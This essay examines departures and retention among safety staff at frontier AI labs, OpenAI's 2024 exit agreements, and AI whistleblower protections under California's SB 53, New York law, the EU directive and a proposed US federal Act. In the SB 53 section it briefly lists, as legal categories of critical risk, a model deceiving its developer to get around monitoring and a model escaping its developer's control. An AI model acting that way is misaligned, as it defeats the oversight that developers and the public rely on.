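Kokotajlo made the count himself and decided who qualified as working on AGI safety. He had left in April, so he must have learned of the later departures from others. Much of the count can still be checked, because Goldman named eight of the leavers besides Sutskever and Leike. The leavers' motives are less clear. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak for all of them, and if he counted Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, OpenAI had fired two of the 14.

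Fourteen out of 30 is 47%, which Goldman's headline correctly called "nearly half". Obsolete later changed this to "more than half". Another Fortune (2024) story referred to about half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff", which could also cover people Kokotajlo's figure did not include, such as those who keep current models from swearing at users or helping them write malware.

Nearly half is a high rate of departure for OpenAI. The venture capital firm SignalFire later put the company's two-year retention at 67%. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months (30 × (1 − 0.67^(1/3))), but the safety group lost more than three times as many.

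OpenAI was also growing quickly, from about 770 employees in late 2023 to 1,700 a year later. Kokotajlo's 30 people would have been about 4% of the company at the start of that period, and the remaining 16 were about 1% at the end. Even if nobody had resigned, the group's share would have fallen by more than half. The company's growth may therefore explain why an employee thinks the safety staff have gone quiet.

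### Which lab keeps its people?

Two companies have compared staff turnover at the labs. SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of new employees were still there after two years. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, and compared how many each company hired with how many left.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) |
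|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Anthropic leads on both measures, but its lead over DeepMind in the first column is too small to mean much. Anyone who had completed two years by the time of the report must have joined by spring 2023, and Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of that year (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*). If 100 people each have an 80% chance of staying, luck alone could easily move the retention rate to 76% or 84%. The 13-point gap with OpenAI is harder to attribute to luck.

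The second column partly measures growth. If two companies each lose 100 people, and one hires 2,200 while the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. If *E* people leave during the year for every 100 employed at its start, and the company hires *r* people for each one who leaves, its headcount grows by (*r* − 1) × *E* percent. Technical staff at Anthropic have grown by about 152% a year since 2022, so *E* is 152 / 21, or about 7. At OpenAI, with growth of 97% a year, *E* is 97 / 4.7, or about 21.

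So OpenAI seems to have lost people about three times as fast, even allowing for growth. This estimate is approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios cover a single year.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire admitted that some of this was to be expected because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up recruiting from larger, older teams. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about 2.6 times as many employees as Anthropic. If SignalFire counted moves without adjusting for company size, the ratio would have been about 2.6 to 1 even if people at both companies had been equally likely to switch.

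Changing how retention is measured can reverse the ranking. Meta came last of the four in SignalFire's May 2025 report. Three months later, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) described new SignalFire data in which Meta ranked first among large technology companies because two engineers had joined for each one who left. According to Semafor, Anthropic and OpenAI were still too small and too young to judge their retention properly.

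SignalFire (2026) gave no retention figures for individual labs, but it put annual attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9%. Anthropic's 80% retention over two years is equivalent to attrition of about 11% a year. Anthropic may still be doing better than those companies, because new employees tend to leave more often than established ones, but its figure is less remarkable than SignalFire's headline about "retention dominance" suggests.

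Anthropic's prospectus might have been a better source, since investors care whether researchers stay. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from it cover cash, computing costs and who controls the company, but don't include a staff turnover rate.

### Pay, shares and rival offers

These figures don't show why people stayed. Fortune (2025) reported that labs were trying to hold on to elite researchers with enormous pay and strict noncompetes, contracts that stop people from joining a rival for a time. A researcher whose LinkedIn profile shows them staying at a lab may want to leave but be bound by a noncompete.

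Meta offered huge sums to researchers at other labs in the summer of 2025. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match the offers, saying that matching them would be unfair to equally talented colleagues Meta had not approached, and that his employees were staying anyway. This is fairly good evidence that something besides salary keeps people at Anthropic. But they also owned shares in a company whose value was rising very fast, so turning down Meta might have been the better financial decision.

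Employees who own shares may also delay leaving until they can sell them. Suppose 100 employees lose faith in a company in February, and 70 of them wait to leave until they can sell their shares after a listing in November. Departures will peak about nine months after the event that caused them, and people may wrongly attribute them to something that happened in November. This will make departures from Anthropic in the months after its listing especially hard to interpret.

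DeepMind's recent losses suggest that risk may have little to do with why people leave. Three current and two former employees told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the race, sinking morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. The chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August 2026 after 27 years at Google to launch a start-up with several colleagues. Of the technical staff who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta would be an unlikely second choice if people mainly wanted leaders who talk frankly about catastrophe, because Mark Zuckerberg complains that his rivals talk about doom too much.

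### Working under a risk one takes seriously

Current employees who speak publicly about the danger sound frightened, but most of them keep working. Hieu Pham of OpenAI wrote in February 2026, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." Tech Brew noted that in the same week, an Anthropic researcher told The New Yorker that he often wondered whether "maybe we should just stop".

Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), which quoted Pham, also reported that most people at these companies were still confident they could steer the technology without great damage to society. That story ran before the summer's break-ins. Axios' November story about unreleased models suggests that confidence has fallen since, but the two stories drew on different people and covered different topics.

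Employees can fear catastrophe without having low morale. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction may find the work more meaningful for that reason, and be miserable only when a manager cancels an experiment. At DeepMind, the complaints about morale concerned more ordinary things than catastrophe. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

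Anthropic's internal staff surveys, broken down by how dangerous employees think the work is, would be much better evidence than a few quotations from people who post on X.

### Hiring people who accept the danger

Anthropic tries to find out whether candidates care about its mission before hiring them. Every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee chosen for the task. An interviewer asked one applicant how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). Other applicants remembered a gentler question about safety decisions that cost revenue, perhaps because interviewers don't have to follow a script. Candidates also describe a moral dilemma they have faced.

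By asking the question about the shares, the company candidly warns recruits that it might stop, but it doesn't tell them what would make it stop. Two former employees said the question had not always been part of the interview, though posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, mention it from 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company's leaders seemed worried about the windfall from a coming listing, which could make many employees rich.

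The question is flawed as a test of character because candidates can learn the approved answer. Those who want the job only for the money have the most reason to learn it, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at top AI companies. One person wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy to see the shares go to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". If interviewers reject people for honest reservations, the remaining candidates will be those who believe the approved answer and those who can convincingly pretend to.

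SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) is an interview with Nick Lewis, who runs sales and marketing recruiting at Anthropic. He said the company would turn away even top candidates who didn't care about its mission. He also credited leaders who admit "when they don't have all the answers", along with company-wide question sessions, written reviews of failed experiments and anonymous forums for feedback. About 88% of people offered technical jobs accepted.

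Lewis's explanation is the closest on record to a direct claim that candour keeps people at a lab. Lewis is a recruiter, and his explanation appeared in an article by an investment firm that wants start-ups to learn from Anthropic. He didn't compare teams with more and less candid leaders, and he was describing openness in general, which may or may not include openness about the chance of a catastrophe.

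Some researchers are attracted to the work partly because of the danger. Anthropic's recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, is aimed at people "drawn to hard problems with real stakes".

### Three explanations

Candour about risk could affect who stays in at least three ways, and each predicts something different about the people who remain.

| Explanation | Who leaves | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
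| Candour builds trust | Fewer people, whatever their view of the risk | Much the same mixture as before |
| Candour drives out the most worried | Mainly people with high risk estimates | Calmer people |
| Candour keeps people who have accepted the risk | Mainly people who think the work should stop | Worried people who carry on anyway |

The first explanation has some support from the merger experiment, in which frank information helped preserve employees' commitment. Anthropic's low rate of departures also fits it, as do the exits from OpenAI after the board crisis, when people like Kokotajlo had stopped trusting Altman. But DeepMind's two-year retention was almost as good as Anthropic's, and its leaders have no comparable reputation for speaking frankly to staff every two weeks. Distrust clearly drives some people out, but that doesn't mean candid talk about extinction makes them stay,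 because Kokotajlo and Leike wanted the company to behave differently.

The departure of safety staff from OpenAI is weaker evidence for the second explanation than it first appears, because the people who left, though the most worried, were already worried when they arrived. Leike had joined OpenAI to work on the problem, and he then moved to Anthropic, whose chief executive often talks about the danger. That would be an odd choice if hearing about the risk drove people away. Samuel Marks's remark that more senior employees at Anthropic are generally more concerned also counts against this explanation. If the most worried people kept leaving, the long-serving employees should be less concerned, unless the founders were so worried to begin with that the departures hardly show.

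At Anthropic, the third explanation fits best. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and it screens recruits for commitment. Nolan reported that on the day of the listing, Coxon was outside the headquarters with more than 100 protesters who wanted to ban AI that builds more powerful AI. The people inside may have been just as afraid, but by his account they expected any rival to be less careful.

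Kokotajlo warned in 2024 that this could happen at any lab. He told Goldman that which views seem reasonable inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives, so it is unsurprising that people at each company conclude its victory would be good for humanity. Brundage also warned his colleagues about groupthink in his farewell post.

Anthropic's staff argue with Amodei on Slack, and hundreds of them signed the 2026 petition, so "less critical" is too crude a description of them. They may be very critical of particular decisions but rarely question whether Anthropic should be building frontier models at all. Job interviews could produce this pattern even if candour had no effect, by screening out people who would ask that question.

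All three explanations also omit employees who think the talk of extinction is overblown, as some prominent researchers do, including Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li. An engineer with this view might get tired of hearing about extinction every two weeks and take a job where it comes up less often. Nobody seems to have counted the people who leave for this reason, and they have little motive to write a resignation letter about it.

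Retention figures can't show why people stay or leave, because the same figure can arise whether or not critics of the work leave at a higher rate. Suppose two labs each have 100 employees, including 30 who think the work should stop. At the first lab, everyone has a 15.5% chance of leaving each year, so after two years 71 people remain, including 21 critics. At the second, critics leave at 30% a year and the others at 10%. That lab would also report 71% retention after two years, but only 15 of the people remaining would be critics.

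The difference matters more at Anthropic than at most companies because its employees have some formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special class of shares for staff, with votes on certain limited matters and no claim on profits. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the board. If the people most likely to vote against the founders have already left, the employees' vote is a weaker check than it appears.

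A lab could find out which explanation is right. Before a frank talk about risk, it could ask 1,000 employees to estimate the risk themselves, then check who was still there a year later. If, for example, 15% of the more worried half had left and 10% of the other half, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The lab would also have to ask employees whether they thought the work should continue, because the second and third explanations differ on that point. An outside body should hold the names, because few employees will answer honestly if their manager can look up what they said.

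## What protects an employee who takes a concern outside?

Most American employers can dismiss staff at any time for almost any reason, so an employee who warns outsiders about a danger has to rely on exceptions to that rule. Contracts can also stop people from speaking after they leave. In 2024, people leaving OpenAI learned that they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company.

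### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Piper wrote that people who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (quoted in Willison, 2024).

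Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, and staff can turn it down. OpenAI instead threatened to take back vested equity, the shares or similar rights that staff had already earned as part of their pay. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called this "egregious and unusual".

A termination letter required people with vested equity to "sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep it, according to an extract from Vox reposted by mhlakhani (2024). In return, the secret agreement offered them only the equity they already had. A court might have refused to enforce it, because each side to a contract normally has to give something new, but an employee would have had to go to court to find out. Someone with $2 million at stake and an 80% chance of winning would still face an expected loss of $400,000, plus legal fees.

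Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Sam Altman apologised the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said of the threat to do so, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, told staff that the long delay in catching the problem "is on me".

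Vox then published documents that made these apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed a termination letter containing the 60-day demand, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the secret agreement. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers that gave the company holding OpenAI's equity sweeping powers over it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. His signature proves only that he had the chance to know, since chief executives sign many long documents without reading them closely. Kwon has less of an excuse, because the demand in his letter was in plain language.

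OpenAI said it would contact former employees who had signed the standard agreement, release them from the ban on criticising the company and confirm that it would not cancel their equity. Bloomberg reported that the release covered "one-directional" agreements, so it may have excluded people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that nobody had confirmed every former employee got the message, and anyone still bound by the agreement couldn't say they were.

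### The complaint to the SEC

That summer, anonymous whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They wanted it to investigate OpenAI's earlier non-disclosure agreements, Reuters reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They also wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July and sent a copy to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024).

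The whistleblowers chose the SEC because its rules forbid companies, including private ones, to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. Their complaint was about whether OpenAI had silenced potential witnesses, so the SEC could act on it without deciding whether AI is dangerous. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, called the contracts illegal in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), but that was an accusation, not a ruling. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders may not learn for years what became of a complaint.

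Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures". The following year he introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too, but in July 2024 it publicly gave up using them in severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). The institute knew of no publicly reported whistleblowing or retaliation at Anthropic between its summer and November 2025 reviews. This could mean that staff had nothing to report, that Anthropic dealt with their concerns internally, or that staff were afraid to speak.

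### Dangers that break no law

Even without a restrictive contract, an employee who warns about catastrophic risk may have no legal protection. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and building a model that might kill millions of people is not in itself a crime.

US federal law protects some government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if no one has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that this protection doesn't cover employees of private companies. They imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee.

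Securities law helps if the concern is also about misleading investors. Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has protected its employees who report suspected securities fraud, as it does at other public companies. An employee who believes that the prospectus hid a known danger could use this protection, but not one who thinks the prospectus is accurate and the danger is unacceptable.

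### California's SB 53

California has tried to fill this gap with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Others had presumably crossed the computing threshold without publishing their figures, which leaves their staff unsure of their rights.

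The strongest protection is for "covered employees", whose job includes "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish covered employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. It also may not use a contract to prevent these reports.

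Employees need "reasonable cause to believe" that their information shows such a danger. They don't have to be right, but the danger has to fit a narrow definition. It must be a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
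- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The Institute for Law & AI points out some odd results. A risk of 49 deaths is too small to count. A risk of hundreds of deaths doesn't count if they are spread over separate incidents, and a cyberattack of any size doesn't count if a person directs it.

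Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects only reports of lawbreaking. But SB 53 expanded what counts as lawbreaking by creating new rules for developers. For example, a developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and a large developer must follow its own published safety framework. Developers also may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken one of these rules can report it to the government under the general law.

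The rule on misleading statements gives leaders another legal reason to be consistent in what they tell staff and the public. If executives tell staff that a model is dangerous but tell the public that it is safe, an employee who heard both can report the public statement as misleading. Executives could also respond to the rule by telling staff less.

Large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must send whoever made the report a monthly update, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

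Employees need only "good faith" to use this channel, but they need "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Suppose a researcher sincerely reports a hunch based on two odd transcripts, and her manager works out who sent the report and demotes her. She used the channel properly but may have no claim under SB 53.

If the case reaches court, the law favours the employee. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge deciding whether to block the punishment temporarily must also consider its chilling effect on her colleagues. In a dispute over whether a researcher broke confidentiality rules or only annoyed her managers, the company would have to produce its evidence.

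The state can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more. Contractors and outside evaluators can't use these protections, and the definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former employees.

Under SB 53, OpenAI could no longer use an agreement like its 2024 exit agreement to stop a covered employee from warning the Attorney General. But that agreement mainly prohibited criticising the company in public, and SB 53 doesn't give anyone a right to do that.

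### New York and the European Union

New York passed a broader protection but later removed it. The original version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, barred retaliation against employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. An amended version signed on 27 March 2026 dropped the whole section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

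New York employees still have their state's general whistleblower law, which in some ways protects them better than SB 53 would. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it covers contractors and protects reports of danger to public health or safety, even if only one person could be harmed. An engineer in New York who fears that a model could kill 20 people may have more protection than a safety researcher in San Francisco with the same fear.

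The European Union protects employees who report lawbreaking, which can include ignoring some AI risks. Its AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including large-scale harm to public health or safety. Article 87 applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, with protection from August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. An employee who reasonably believes that a lab has skipped a proper risk assessment can report that as a breach.

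The directive also protects contractors, job applicants, former staff and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. People can also go straight to a public authority.

Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who go public. It protects them if they have reported the breach to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to think the breach may pose an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". It also protects them if reporting to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

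Few frontier lab employees can count on these rights, because most work in the United States. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, which is also outside the EU.

### The proposed federal Act

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties, would protect current and former lab employees and contractors across the country. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or list the ways the harm must happen.

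Employees could take these reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, their supervisor or someone else at the company with the power to investigate. If the company retaliated, they could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and after 180 days without a final decision they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get their job back with double back pay and compensation. The company could not use a contract to take these rights away or force the dispute into private arbitration first.

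Double back pay may matter less at a lab than elsewhere, because much of an employee's wealth can be in shares. An engineer who loses a year's salary of $400,000 would get $800,000, but might also lose $3 million in shares that were about to vest. The bill doesn't mention equity, so the engineer would have to recover the value of those shares as part of the compensation.

Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improved on the original bill by adding contractors, but the original already covered them. Attaching the proposal to the defence bill was more important, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. The Great American AI Act, a draft of broader AI legislation, has its own whistleblower protections.

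None of this was law in early December 2026. The original bill had been in a Senate committee for more than a year, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and Congress was still working on the defence bill. Staff in California could rely on SB 53 and those in New York on the state's general law, but employees in most other states had little or no protection for reporting a danger that broke no law.

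### What the labs promise

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. In October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The three-page policy gave the legal team a central role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* called this a major conflict of interest, because the same lawyers would have to defend the company.

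In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its policy on reporting concerns with a 13-page version that gives more responsibility to a compliance team. The new policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, whose review can reach the board's safety committee. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two working days and give an update within 30. After closing a retaliation case, it also promises to check on the employee 30 to 45 days later.

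The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at labs, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five most important. OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received the recommendations.

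AIWI still found serious gaps. The policy has no procedure for appealing a decision, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. It is also unclear whether a court would enforce the promise not to retaliate. But OpenAI doesn't restrict which employees can use the anonymous channel for concerns under SB 53, so the channel may be open to more employees than the law requires.

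Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had a private whistleblowing policy and expected to share more soon. It has since published a policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, staff can report anonymously through an outside service, and evaluation organisations that work with Anthropic can apparently use it too. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published.

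| Company | Published policy | Who receives reports | Anonymous? | Route to the board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance team | Yes | Possibly, through its safety committee |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Yes, by an employee's earlier account |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | None as of January 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public |

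According to that employee, Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, handled reports for Anthropic's board. Someone with a complaint about him might not have felt comfortable taking it to her.

AIWI's campaign, *Publish your whistleblowing policies*, rates companies on whether they disclose their policies, not on whether those policies work. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. The Future of Life Institute asks harder questions in a survey of the companies, including whether staff can report credible safety concerns when no rule has been broken, and whether investigators can examine senior managers and hire outside experts without permission (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

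The best evidence would be figures on how many people reported a concern, how many reports changed a decision and how many of those people were still employed a year later. According to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for the major labs to release their policies, none of them published such figures in 2025. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees.

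Some advocates advise against internal channels altogether. AIWI cites research showing that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who had reported internally. But that doesn't prove internal reporting is more dangerous. If 95 out of 100 whistleblowers report internally and all 100 face the same risk of retaliation, 95% of the cases will involve internal reports. AIWI's advice to talk to an independent lawyer first is sound either way.

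### An engineer who thinks the risk is 5%

Suppose an engineer at a large lab in San Francisco thinks a new model has a 5% chance of helping someone release a pathogen that kills 5,000 people. Her managers studied the same model and put the chance at 0.1%. They followed the company's safety procedures, reported their view honestly and decided to release the model.

A lawyer would first ask whether her belief is reasonable. If she started at 0.1%, reaching 5% would take evidence about 53 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Three independent test results, each four times as likely if the model is dangerous, would raise her estimate to about 6%. If she can show those results to a judge, her 5% will look reasonable even if the managers turn out to be right, but it may not if she has only a bad feeling.

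SB 53 sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk. In 2010, a federal appeals court considered similar wording in the case of a US Park Police chief who lost her job after telling a newspaper that her force was understaffed. The court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Under that approach, a 5% chance of 5,000 deaths (250 expected deaths) would make a strong case. Even at the managers' 0.1%, the expected toll is five deaths, so they would have trouble calling the risk trivial.

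The employee's protection also depends on her job and on whom she tells. The table applies if her belief is reasonable. Its last column covers a colleague in Dublin who thinks the company's risk assessment breached the AI Act.

| She tells | SB 53, if her job covers safety incidents | California law, if it doesn't | Proposed federal Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Probably protected | Not protected | Probably protected | Protected through the company's channel |
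| A regulator | Protected, if she chooses the right one | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Protected in some cases |

SB 53 doesn't mention boards, but it protects reports to people with authority over the employee, and directors probably count. If she uses the anonymous channel, the company might not share her report with directors for three months, and it may have released the model by then. OpenAI's policy on AI safety concerns would cover her even if her job had nothing to do with safety, though she might not be able to enforce it. Anthropic's published policy wouldn't help her, because her managers followed the rules and she disagrees only with their risk estimate.

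**A regulator.** An engineer's safest choice in California is the Attorney General. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but it doesn't list that office among those to whom a covered employee can report a danger that breaks no law. An engineer who sent her warning there might therefore lose her protection. If her job doesn't cover safety incidents, she would need evidence of lawbreaking to be protected, such as a memo in which managers privately agreed with her 5% risk estimate while the company publicly called the risk negligible.

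**An outside evaluator.** METR might understand her evidence better than any government office, but it isn't a public authority or part of the company. The federal bill would protect a report to someone "working for the employer" with the power to investigate, and a lawyer could try to argue that this includes an evaluator the lab has hired. Without that protection, she would need the company's permission. Even an official contact can get into trouble, if Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal from OpenAI is right.

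Going to a journalist would be her riskiest option, especially if she shared test results. Federal trade secret law lets people disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not to a reporter. None of these American laws gives the last-resort protection that the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. Her colleague in Dublin might be protected if an authority had failed to act on an earlier report, or if the danger was imminent or manifest. A 5% chance of thousands of deaths next month might qualify, but a 5% chance sometime in the next decade probably wouldn't.

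Telling the Attorney General is the engineer's safest legal choice, but the model may still come out on schedule. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The office would also need someone who could judge whether the 5% or the 0.1% estimate was closer to the truth. According to Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, it has announced that it is hiring an AI expert. If the office does nothing, she can stay quiet and keep her job, or call a reporter and lose her legal protection.
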